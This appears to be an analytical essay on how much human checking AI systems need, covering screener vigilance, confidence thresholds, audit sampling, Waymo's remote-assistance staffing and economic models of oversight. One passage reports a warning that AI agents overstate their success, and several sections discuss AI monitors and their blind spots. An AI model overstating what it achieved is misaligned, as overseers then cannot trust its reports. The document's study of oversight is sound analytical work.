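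The case for shorter shifts is weaker than Mackworth's results might suggest. EU rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of X-ray inspection. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners continue for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. Over four months, both groups caught about 86% of the planted threats, although the longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes. A laboratory study, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, also found no decline over an hour, with or without breaks, but breaks reduced distress.

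In the field study, detection declined over a session only when bags arrived quickly, because the screeners sped up. A company with too few checkers may therefore catch fewer errors as well as keep people waiting. Extra staff might help more by slowing the pace than by shortening shifts. Choosing good checkers could also help, since differences between individual screeners explained far more of the variation in detection than time or pace did.

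People tend to miss the same errors, which makes a second reviewer less useful. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. In the opening example, the first reviewer spends about 14 hours per error caught, and the second would spend about 35 hours on each additional one. If the second reviewer instead finds only a fifth of what the first missed, the total is 68%, and each additional catch takes about 104 hours.

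Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double review reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not. Results also depend on how reviewers' answers are combined. Epping and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which 10% of blood cell images showed cancer and individuals missed 51.1% of those images. Majority votes of seven people missed even more, because voting tends to amplify errors that most people make. Letting any one reviewer raise an alarm avoids this but produces more false alarms.

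Chen and Howe compared double review with planted targets at the same total workload. Under double review, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as at a breast screening service in Victoria, Australia. With planted targets, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The planted targets made people more willing to report a target, but Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The volunteers searched for letters and simulated tumors, so trained radiologists might perform differently.

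Answering requests is the only one of these remedies that reduces the number of staff needed. It also gives people a reason to look closely, provided that enough of the requests matter. If too few do, people may start to answer by habit, as can happen with coding agents' permission requests. In the earlier example, where 10,000 requests included 60 errors, only one request in 167 mattered. Cutting 9,000 needless requests would raise that to about one in 17.

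*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they run, because reviewing only the finished output does not reliably catch errors. Such supervision may be worthwhile for irreversible actions, but for routine work it would bring back the long, uneventful watching that people do badly. If people only answer requests, however, d is zero for every error the software fails to flag.

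## Can people check only flagged cases or a sample?

A company saves the most labor if people check only the cases the AI flags, but this works only if the AI has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. Researchers call the method selective prediction. The system estimates how likely it is to be right about each case, acts alone if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person. Platforms sort posts this way, and driverless cars do something similar. Daw and colleagues define a car as needing human help when it faces "an unacceptable level of uncertainty".

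### Choosing a confidence threshold

Suppose an AI handles a million cases a day, gets 1% of them wrong and attaches one of four confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Cases per day | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 900,000 | 900 |
| 99% | 60,000 | 600 |
| 90% | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 15,000 | 6,000 |

The 1.5% of cases in which the AI is least confident contain 60% of the errors, so the company should refer those to people first. The next table shows what happens as the company raises the confidence threshold below which it refers cases, assuming each check takes 3 minutes and people catch every error they see.

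| AI acts alone at | Share handled automatically | Error rate among those cases | Cases referred | Checking time per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 100% | 1% | 0 | – |
| 90% or more | 98.5% | 0.41% | 15,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| 99% or more | 96% | 0.16% | 40,000 | 30 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| Never | 0% | – | 1,000,000 | 50 hours |

Plotting the second column against the third gives a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the AI handles alone, and risk is the error rate among them. The more useful the AI's confidence is, the longer the curve stays low as coverage rises toward 100%.

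The right threshold depends on what an error costs. If an error costs $100 and an hour of checking costs $30, it is worth spending 30 minutes to catch one but not 5 hours. The company should then let the AI act alone at 99% confidence or more, which leaves 2,000 hours of checking a day.

### What calibration means

An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Engineers test this by grouping cases by confidence and comparing the AI's answers in each group with the correct ones. The AI in the example is perfectly calibrated.

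Calibration alone doesn't make selective prediction work. An AI that reported 99% confidence in every case would also be calibrated here, because it is right 99% of the time overall, but its confidence wouldn't help the company choose which cases to refer. If the company referred 4% of cases at random, people would see only 4% of the errors, compared with 85% when it refers the least confident 4%.

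An AI can also rank its answers well but be too confident in all of them. Engineers can fix that by raising the threshold if they know about it, but they can't detect it from the staff's workload. If answers marked 99.9% certain were right only 99.5% of the time, 4,500 errors a day would go through instead of 900, while people received the same 100,000 referrals.

### How well do AI systems know when they are wrong?

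During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals they could already handle, but on freeways they drove into closed construction zones without asking. Adjusting a single threshold for asking would not fix both problems, because raising it would produce more questions at dark signals and lowering it would let more cars into construction zones.

Engineers can estimate a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. All three methods can fail if the model has learned something false, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

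The usual way of scoring AI tests also rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

For coding agents, small doubts also add up. An agent that takes 50 steps and is 99% sure of each should be only about 60% sure of the finished work, if the steps can fail independently. It may also have misunderstood the request, in which case every step can look right even if the result is wrong. Owen and Bye's earlier warning that AI will overstate its results came from hard research problems, where an agent's own report of success is probably least reliable.

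People could spend much less time checking if AI agents were better at identifying their own failures. In the earlier example of three-hour programming tasks, an agent with a 79% success rate took 68 minutes of human time per task, including a 30-minute check. If the agent flagged every failure and nothing else, people could skip the check, and the time would fall to 38 minutes. For an agent with a 46% success rate, the time would fall from 127 minutes to 97. This is a smaller proportion because people would still have to do most of the tasks themselves.

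An AI's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. An AI calibrated on past cases may be badly calibrated on new kinds of cases, and the long tail contains many of these. Daw and colleagues point out that a company may be able to know the limits of its driving software only by tightly restricting where the cars go.

### Errors that nobody refers

In the example, 900 errors a day carry 99.9% confidence and never reach a person. If r is the share of errors that the AI refers, the error rate after checking is:

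final error rate = e × (1 − r × d)

With the threshold at 99.9%, r is 91%. If people catch 90% of the errors they see, the final error rate is 0.18%. If they catch all of them, it is 0.09%, and extra staff or training can't lower it further unless people see different cases.

A company can learn about confident errors from complaints and accidents, but many errors cause neither. Alternatively, it can audit cases that the AI did not refer. In the example, a person would check 1,000 such cases, taking 50 hours, to find one error, so auditing is an inefficient way to catch errors but a good way to estimate how common they are. If an audit of 30,000 unreferred cases found 30 errors, the error rate among all such cases would probably be between 0.07% and 0.14%.

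The company should choose most of the sample at random, because a sample of suspicious-looking cases would miss the errors that look fine. But a random sample can easily miss rare situations. If one case in 10,000 involves a closed road, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. Auditors also need a separate sample of the rare situations they already know to be dangerous.

### A second AI check

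A company can also have another AI check the work before a person sees it, as some programming teams do. If the second AI catches a share a of the errors, a person then reads every case it passed, and the two miss errors independently, the error rate is:

final error rate = e × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Suppose the first AI makes 10,000 errors in a million cases, the second catches 90% of them, and people catch 80% of the errors they see. The second AI misses 1,000 errors and people miss 200 of those, so the final error rate is 0.02%.

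This requires people to read almost every case, which takes about 50,000 hours at 3 minutes each. Reading only the cases that the second AI flags takes far less time. If that AI also raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct cases, people read 18,900 cases in 945 hours. But an error then gets fixed only if both the AI and the person catch it, so 2,800 errors remain instead of 200. A company can therefore advertise two layers of checking and still leave 14 times as many errors as the formula above gives.

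The formula also assumes that the AI and the person have different weaknesses. But in the earlier billing example, both might accept the faulty rule about duplicate payments. In the next table, some errors look right to both, but the second AI still catches 90% of all errors, and a person reading all the cases would still catch 80%.

| Errors that neither can see | Share of the AI's misses that people catch | Errors that remain |
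|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 200 |
| 200 | 65% | 347 |
| 500 | 42% | 579 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

If 5% of the original errors (500) are invisible to both checks, 579 errors remain, almost three times the 200 that the formula predicts. Adding another reader as good as the first, but with the same blind spot, would only reduce the total to about 512. With no shared blind spot, that reader would reduce it from 200 to 40.

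Testing the AI and the people separately cannot reveal this problem, because each has the same score in every row of the table. The company has to measure how many of the second AI's misses people catch, which it could do by planting errors that the AI has already failed to notice. Even the AI's detection rate can be uncertain if the test is small. For example, the 17% miss rate in Anthropic's test of 52 unwanted agent actions is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

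### The rule of three

Auditors who find no errors have still learned something about the error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so:

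e ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An auditor who wants to show that an AI is at least 99.9% reliable therefore needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases with no errors, because a less reliable AI would make more than three errors in that many cases on average. For 99% confidence, the auditor needs about 4,600 cases.

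As an AI becomes more reliable, people have fewer errors to correct but must check more cases to prove its reliability. The next table compares these two workloads for an AI that handles a million cases a day and needs a new proof every 30 days. The comparison assumes that correcting an error takes 30 minutes, that checking a case takes 3 minutes, and that somebody eventually notices every error.

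| Reliability | Errors in 30 days | Hours to correct them | Clean cases needed for proof | Hours to check those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 99.999% | 300 | 150 | 300,000 | 15,000 |

The work of correcting errors is proportional to the error rate e, while the work of proving that the AI is reliable is proportional to 1/e. Each additional nine of accuracy therefore divides the correction work by ten and multiplies the proof work by ten. With these numbers, the two are equal at 99.99% accuracy, and at 99.999% proof takes 100 times as much work as correction.

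The size of the sample needed to show a given reliability doesn't depend on how many cases the AI handles. To show 99.9% reliability, people have to check 3,000 cases, which is 0.3% of one day's work at a company with a million cases a day but three full days' work at a company with 1,000 a day.

The proof usually takes more work than the table suggests. An AI whose true error rate is half the permitted maximum has only a 22% chance of making no errors in a sample of the required size. Auditors can allow for one error, but they then need about 4,750 cases instead of 3,000 to show 99.9% accuracy. They have to choose the number of allowed errors in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes pass an AI that should fail.

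Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 0.17%. Showing that at least 99.9% of cases are correct would take a clean sample of 5,000. In general, a clean audit shows that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of cases sampled and d is the share of errors the auditors catch. A company therefore needs to know its auditors' detection rate to interpret a clean audit, and that rate may fall as errors become rarer.

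### When the proof has to be repeated

A sample with no errors found is evidence about one version of an AI in one set of conditions. A software release can introduce new errors, a new city has different roads, and a change in the confidence threshold alters which cases the AI refers to a person. In content moderation, conditions can change even if the company changes nothing, because users invent new slang and scams.

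In July 2026, Waymo said it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun validating its technology on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said such constant changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the miles Waymo has already driven (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

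Waymo combines the results of all its software releases because dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce the comparison's statistical power. The combined results are a reasonable way to judge the service's overall effect on safety, but they are much weaker evidence about the latest release, which could be worse than average without visibly changing the total. Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether each release is ready.

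Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars handle freeway construction. Sataua reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from late July, but by November California had barred them. The state will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and other hazards.

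By the rule of three, a repaired car would have to handle 3,000 closures without a failure to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. Miles of open freeway wouldn't count toward that total. The rule also requires independent cases, so 3,000 trips past the same row of cones wouldn't count either, because a car that handles one layout correctly will probably do so again.

A company can avoid some of the repeated work by keeping old cases whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it has 300,000 of them and a new release changes the AI's answer in 1%. People need to look at only those 3,000 cases, which takes 150 hours instead of the 15,000 needed to check them all. However, the stored cases don't include anything new that has appeared since the company collected them. They also become less representative if engineers use them to improve the software, since the AI may do better on those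 cases than on others. For a driverless car, replaying a recording isn't enough either, because other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had driven differently.

### 275 million miles without a death

Proving reliability on the road takes less labor in one respect, since nobody has to check each mile to find out whether someone died, but deaths are so rare that the cars must drive very far. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

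Waymo's fleet could now cover the distance much faster, in about 16 months at the four million miles a week it was driving in February 2026. Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

Passing 275 million miles completes the proof only if nobody died. Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries and count crashes regardless of fault. They imply about three such crashes through June, compared with roughly 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

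The next table shows how much uncertainty would remain if nobody had died in any of these miles.

| Record | Miles | Highest death rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, October 2026 | 300 million | 1.0 |
| Waymo, Phoenix, June 2026 | 92.1 million | 3.3 |
| Tesla's robotaxis, December 2026 | 10 million | 30 |
| Waymo, Atlanta, June 2026 | 8.6 million | 35 |

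So even a perfect record in Atlanta would not rule out a death rate more than 30 times the human one. Waymo's results elsewhere make such a rate very unlikely, but relying on them assumes that Atlanta's roads are similar enough. Tesla's total may include miles with a human supervisor, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, which would make the evidence about its driverless cars even weaker.

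A single software release has the same problem. A release used for three months at four million miles a week covers 52 million miles, less than a fifth of the required distance. Waymo would usually replace it long before anyone could learn much about it from the record of deaths.

Cars would have to drive even farther to show that they are clearly better than people. Kalra and Paddock found that a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% lower death rate. Reimer thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Showing that they are ten times safer would take at least 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 13 years at Waymo's February pace. A lower standard of proof would shorten the test. At the 50% confidence level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough to show that cars match human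 drivers.

Injuries provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In a week of four million miles, that is about 3 crashes instead of 15, so Waymo could tell within a week or two if a new release was as dangerous as a human driver.

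A smaller decline would take longer to notice. If a release raised the rate of injury crashes by half, from 0.67 to 1 per million miles, Waymo would need about 43 million miles, or more than ten weeks of driving, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A release could therefore be worse than the previous one, though still far safer than human drivers, without anyone noticing for much of the time it is in use.

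Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone and recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Waymo has since reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the events leading to the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can provide evidence about deadly situations before a driverless car meets them on the road. But the results depend on how realistically the simulation represents other people's behavior, and reconstructions of human crashes leave out mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

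## Does better reliability mean fewer checkers?

A company can make its AI more reliable every year and still need more people to check it. The load is V × f × h, so it changes as follows:

new load ÷ old load = (new V ÷ old V) × (new f ÷ old f) × (new h ÷ old h)

The load falls only if this product is less than 1, which means the flag rate and the handling time together must fall faster than the volume grows. A lower error rate saves labor only if it leads the company to give people fewer cases, quicker cases or fewer repairs.

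The workload for human checkers can rise or fall. TikTok cut the number of moderators it had in the EU while its audience there grew, but code review work increased at companies that used AI heavily.

### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (October 2026) that Waymo wanted to expand from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The information comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Waymo did not immediately comment.

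At Waymo's February 2026 ratio of 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, 8,000 vehicles would need about 190 agents on duty and 20,000 would need about 470. Keeping 470 on duty would take roughly 2,000 to 2,300 employees. To run 20,000 vehicles with only 70 agents on duty, Waymo would have to cut requests per vehicle by 85%, assuming that each request takes as long to handle as it does now. To get there by the end of 2027, requests per vehicle would have to halve about every eight months from February 2026.

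McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling but gave no rate, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether an 85% cut is realistic. Motional may have cut its requests by almost 90%, but that took more than three years.

A larger pool would save some seats. If 70 seats were just enough to keep fewer than 5% of requests waiting, the square-root rule would give about 415 seats instead of 470 for 20,000 cars. Waymo might lose that saving if it also kept a reserve for blackouts.

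The number of vehicles is also an imperfect measure of volume. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty cars can need help too. If Waymo cut the empty share of miles from 50% to 40%, it could carry the same passengers the same distance with one-sixth fewer miles. At a constant rate of requests per mile, its agents would have one-sixth less work even though the cars drove no better.

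### The remaining cases can take longer

Suppose 90% of requests are confirmations that take 20 seconds and 10% are blocked roads that take 5 minutes. The average request takes 48 seconds. If engineers eliminate every confirmation, the number of requests falls by 90%, but the total time spent on them falls by only 37.5%, because the blocked roads took up most of it.

Economists use the term "management by exception" for leaving the difficult cases to people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) model organizations in which less knowledgeable workers do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to experts. When AI can do what an ordinary worker does, some people move from routine work to solving problems. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a similar shift toward exceptions, validation and supervision when companies automate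 to save money.

Neither source measures how long an exception takes to handle. Waymo's Event Response Team, for example, probably won't handle collisions faster as the software improves, since each one still requires calls to the police, the passenger and a towing company.

However, cases that are easy to automate are not always quick for people to handle. Guiding a Motional car around an obstacle may have taken longer than answering a simple question, so removing the obstacle requests could have lowered the average handling time. Better tools can also help people resolve hard cases faster.

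Many economic models assume that an expert can do everything the AI can and needs less time for a referred case than for a whole task. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead assumes that people and AI have different strengths and that a person solves each referred problem independently. Specializing in the AI's failures is then worthwhile only if people are more likely to solve those problems than problems in general. They might be if the AI misses sarcasm that people recognize, but probably not if it fails on photographs too blurred for anyone to read.

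*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI errors and the time people spend checking them to a model of workers and experts. In the model, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. When AI takes over routine work, for example, a company needs fewer workers at first, but its experts still receive about as many difficult cases. The number of workers per expert can fall without the company hiring more experts. If a team of 100 workers and 10 experts loses 50 workers, it goes from 10 workers per expert to 5.

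In the model, a more capable AI doesn't necessarily make fewer errors. That is reasonable if companies keep giving the AI new kinds of work, but it may overstate the checking needed if the AI keeps doing the same job.

### Cheaper service can attract more use

If checking becomes cheaper and the company lowers its price, customers may use the service more, which economists call a rebound effect. Its size depends on how much of the price goes toward checking.

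Waymo's 70 seats in February provided about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, which would cost 88 cents at an assumed $30 an hour. If better software halved that time and Waymo passed on the entire saving, a $20 ride would become 44 cents cheaper. Even if every 1% price cut brought 2% more rides, Waymo would provide less than 5% more rides, and total staff time would still fall by almost 48%.

Code could be different, because human review may be a large part of the cost when an agent writes it. In the extreme case where review is the entire cost, halving the review needed for each piece of code would halve the price. If customers were as responsive to price as in the taxi example, demand would quadruple and total review work would double.

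There is good evidence that use is growing, but little evidence that cheaper checking is the reason. Hubbard's record month followed a sluggish summer, and Waymo had also added cars and expanded its service areas. Waymo's plan for 20,000 vehicles depends on a $5 billion loan, which explains growth more directly than a saving of a few cents per ride.

Radiology is a popular example of automation that didn't eliminate a profession. According to pushandutt's *How to AI?*, radiologists are in greater demand and earn more, despite forecasts that AI would replace them. Cheaper scans could be part of the reason, but so could an aging population or a shortage of trained doctors.

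### Better systems move into harder settings

Within a week in late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Reuters also lists plans for London, Tokyo and Singapore, where cars drive on the left, and for Canada, which has long winters.

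Suppose cars need help once every 100 hours on familiar streets and once every 10 hours in new areas. Engineers halve both rates, but the company moves 20% of its driving, which had all been on familiar streets, to new areas. Requests for help then rise 40%, from 1 to 1.4 per 100 hours, even though the software has improved in both places.

McNamara's letter is evidence against such a large effect at Waymo, because requests per mile had fallen while the company was expanding. New areas become familiar with time, so the extra work may be temporary unless the company keeps opening more.

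Companies sometimes retreat from a hard setting too. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* lists seven ways AI changes jobs, including "quality-driven reversion", in which a company withdraws or redesigns automation because the results aren't good enough. Waymo similarly withdrew from freeways in November 2026, although a regulator prompted the decision. After a retreat, the software sends fewer requests to people, but people may have to resume the work it was doing.

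### How the three changes combine

The next table starts from Waymo's 70 seats for 3,000 vehicles and assumes that the number of seats changes in proportion to the load.

| Vehicles | Requests per vehicle | Handling time | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | February 2026 level | February 2026 level | 70 |
| 20,000 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 467 |
| 20,000 | Down 50% | Unchanged | 233 |
| 20,000 | Down 85% | Unchanged | 70 |
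| 20,000 | Down 85% | Doubled | 140 |
| 20,000 | Down 95% | Unchanged | 23 |
| 20,000 | Down 95% | Tripled | 70 |
| 40,000 | Down 85% | Doubled | 280 |

Cutting requests by 95% instead of 85% leaves a third as many, so it has the same effect on staffing as cutting the handling time by two-thirds. If each remaining request takes three times as long, the company needs as many staff as it would with the 85% cut.

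The 23 seats are probably too few in practice. Small workloads need proportionally more spare seats, and a company with 20,000 cars would want more than 23 people available when a city loses power. A legal minimum, such as the one in China's guideline, could also keep the number of seats high however rarely the cars need help.

### When does checking a case stop paying?

In many jobs the company decides which cases people check, so f depends on costs as well as on the software. Checking a case is worthwhile if:

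e × d × loss > cost of the check

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. It is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the checker notices, times the damage the error would cause. If a check costs $1, an error costs $500 and the checker catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.25%. Below that rate, checking every case costs more than it saves.

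The next table keeps the $1 check and the 80% detection rate but varies the loss.

| Loss from one error | Checking stops paying below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 error in 40 cases |
| $500 | 1 error in 400 |
| $50,000 | 1 error in 40,000 |
| $5 million | 1 error in 4 million |

Checking high-loss cases can therefore remain worthwhile through several rounds of improvement in the AI. Suppose a company handles a million cases a day, and an error could lose $50,000 in each of 10,000 cases and $50 in each of the rest. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking a high-loss case prevents an average loss of $400, while checking any other case prevents an average loss of only 40 cents. It makes sense for people to check only the 10,000 high-loss cases.

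If engineers then make the AI a hundred times more reliable, each check of a high-loss case still prevents $4 of losses on average. The company should keep checking all 10,000 cases, so it needs just as many checkers as before. If its business has also doubled, it needs twice as many. After another tenfold improvement, each check would save only 40 cents, which is less than it costs.

The break-even point also depends on how well people check. If rare errors make checkers less attentive and d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the break-even error rate for a $500 loss doubles to 0.5%, so the company would stop checking sooner, partly because its checkers have become worse. If checkers sometimes overrule a correct answer, the company also has to subtract that damage from the benefit of checking.

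A company may also ignore losses that fall on others. If an error does $500 of damage but costs the company only $100, the company will stop checking once the error rate falls to 1.25%, five times the rate at which stopping would make sense for everyone affected. The delay to an ambulance caused by a stalled Waymo in San Francisco is a loss of this kind, unless the city can make the company pay for it.

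Even when checking every case no longer pays, a company still needs to audit a random sample, because it can't apply the rule without knowing the error rate, e.

### Why companies may stop short of full automation

Kyle Vogt explained Cruise's use of remote assistants in a 2023 comment quoted by Gizmodo. He wrote that the cars already needed so little help that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that human review was useful in certain situations.

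The arithmetic supports him. If drivers and assistants both earn $30 an hour, replacing the driver in each car with one assistant for every 20 cars cuts the labor cost from $30 to $1.50 per hour of driving. Doubling that to 40 cars per assistant saves only another 75 cents.

The argument is weaker for a larger fleet. Cutting 20 seats to 10 would have saved Cruise, with its 400 cars, about $2.6 million a year. Halving the staff for 20,000 Waymo cars, at February's ratio, would save about $61 million a year. The same software runs in every car, so an improvement that Cruise couldn't justify might pay for itself many times over at Waymo.

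*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of this choice, in which a company pays for more accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labor it saves. Because each improvement tends to cost more than the last, the cheapest option is often partial automation, with people doing the remaining work. The paper treats this as a lasting arrangement in many jobs, rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

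They applied the model to 420 computer vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. For individual companies, it was worthwhile to automate work that accounted for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks. When one AI service could serve every company in the economy, that share rose sharply, and the AI usually took over most of each task it was used for.

The cost of improvement affects the number of checkers. In an invented example, a company handles a million cases a day, sends 10% of them to people at $1 per check, and can cut that share tenfold for $5 million each time. Going from 10% to 1% saves about $33 million a year. Going from 1% to 0.1% would save only $3.3 million a year, so if the company wants its money back within a year, it stops at 1% and pays for 10,000 checks a day.

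A company with ten million cases a day would make the second cut, because doing so would save $33 million. It would stop at 0.1%, which also leaves 10,000 checks a day. So if every tenfold cut costs the same, a company can grow tenfold without needing more checkers. But if the second cut costs $50 million, the larger company also stops at 1% and needs 100,000 checks a day.

Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work resembles the first assumption, while Li and colleagues' model is closer to the second. Their estimates come from computer vision, and the cost of accuracy could rise differently in driving or programming. The model also treats people's work as resolving the AI's remaining uncertainty, which describes referred cases well but not errors the AI makes with confidence.

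People's share of the work may shrink slowly even if all of it is eventually automated. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law of time, which is slower in the long run than any fixed percentage decline per year. Under one simple power law, the share halves between year 10 and year 20, then takes until year 40 to halve again. If total work grew by 10% a year, people would have about 30% more to do in year 20 than in year 10. The model covers all tasks in an economy, so it is only a loose guide to checking.

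### O-ring models and the weakest step

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after it. In this model, one badly done step can ruin the whole product, so the value of the work depends on the quality of every step multiplied together:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Better AI makes the steps people still do more valuable. Suppose AI does nine steps of a job and a person does the tenth. If each AI step succeeds 90% of the time, all nine succeed only 39% of the time, so raising the person's success rate from 90% to 100% adds about 4 good products per 100 attempts. If each AI step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same improvement adds almost 10.

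Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when AI takes over some steps of a job, people can focus on the rest. In their model, workers' income can rise under partial automation, and forecasts that average how much of each job AI can do will overstate job losses. But higher income doesn't necessarily mean more jobs, because a company with ten checkers could pay the best one more and dismiss the others.

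The assumption that steps multiply fits some work better than other work. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas gives the example of a programmer whose code only partially works, and thinks this kind of dependence between steps is plausible for most real production. But a wrong decision about one social media post doesn't spoil the decisions about other posts. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks, notes that its sharp results depend on multiplication across all workers and on perfect sorting of skilled workers into the same companies. Companies also have more reason to automate the last human step if it becomes very valuable.

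Better AI can also reduce the number of steps that need checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A company can have a person check the AI's work after every step, or let the AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again.

Suppose a job has five steps, each check takes 10 minutes, and the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Checking every step takes an average of 56 minutes, including checks of repeated attempts, while checking only the final result takes 17. If the AI succeeds at each step only 50% of the time, checking every step takes 100 minutes and checking only the final result takes 320. A more reliable AI can therefore make it worthwhile to redesign the whole job, and the need for checking may drop quickly after a period of slow progress.

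The chain can even include a step that people do better. In one of the researchers' examples, a person would do the middle of three steps in less time than the AI. But giving all three steps to the AI and checking once takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever does it faster. Demirer and colleagues found that AI-performed steps cluster together in data on how people use AI, as the model predicts. This supports the idea of chains but doesn't measure the checking time they save.

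The model's main weakness is its assumption that checkers recognize every failure and that a long chain takes no longer to check than its last step. The researchers note that chaining can still be worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time. Missed errors are a bigger problem. In the example with 90% success, if a checker catches 80% of failures, about 12% of accepted work would be wrong with one final check, compared with about 10% with five separate checks. If the longer piece of work is harder to inspect and the checker catches only 50% of failures, the figure for one final check rises to about 26%.

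### When checking costs more than doing the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the falling cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. They assume that AI gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while verification depends on scarce human time:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

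A programmer may learn within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they also cost more. If an expert has three times the experience and four times the wage, verification costs a third more.

In the model, a company can safely use AI only if the AI costs less than a person and checking its work costs less than the budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues predict a growing set of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check, and argue that companies will have a financial incentive to use AI for them anyway. Companies could then check less because checking has become too expensive, even if the AI still makes costly mistakes.

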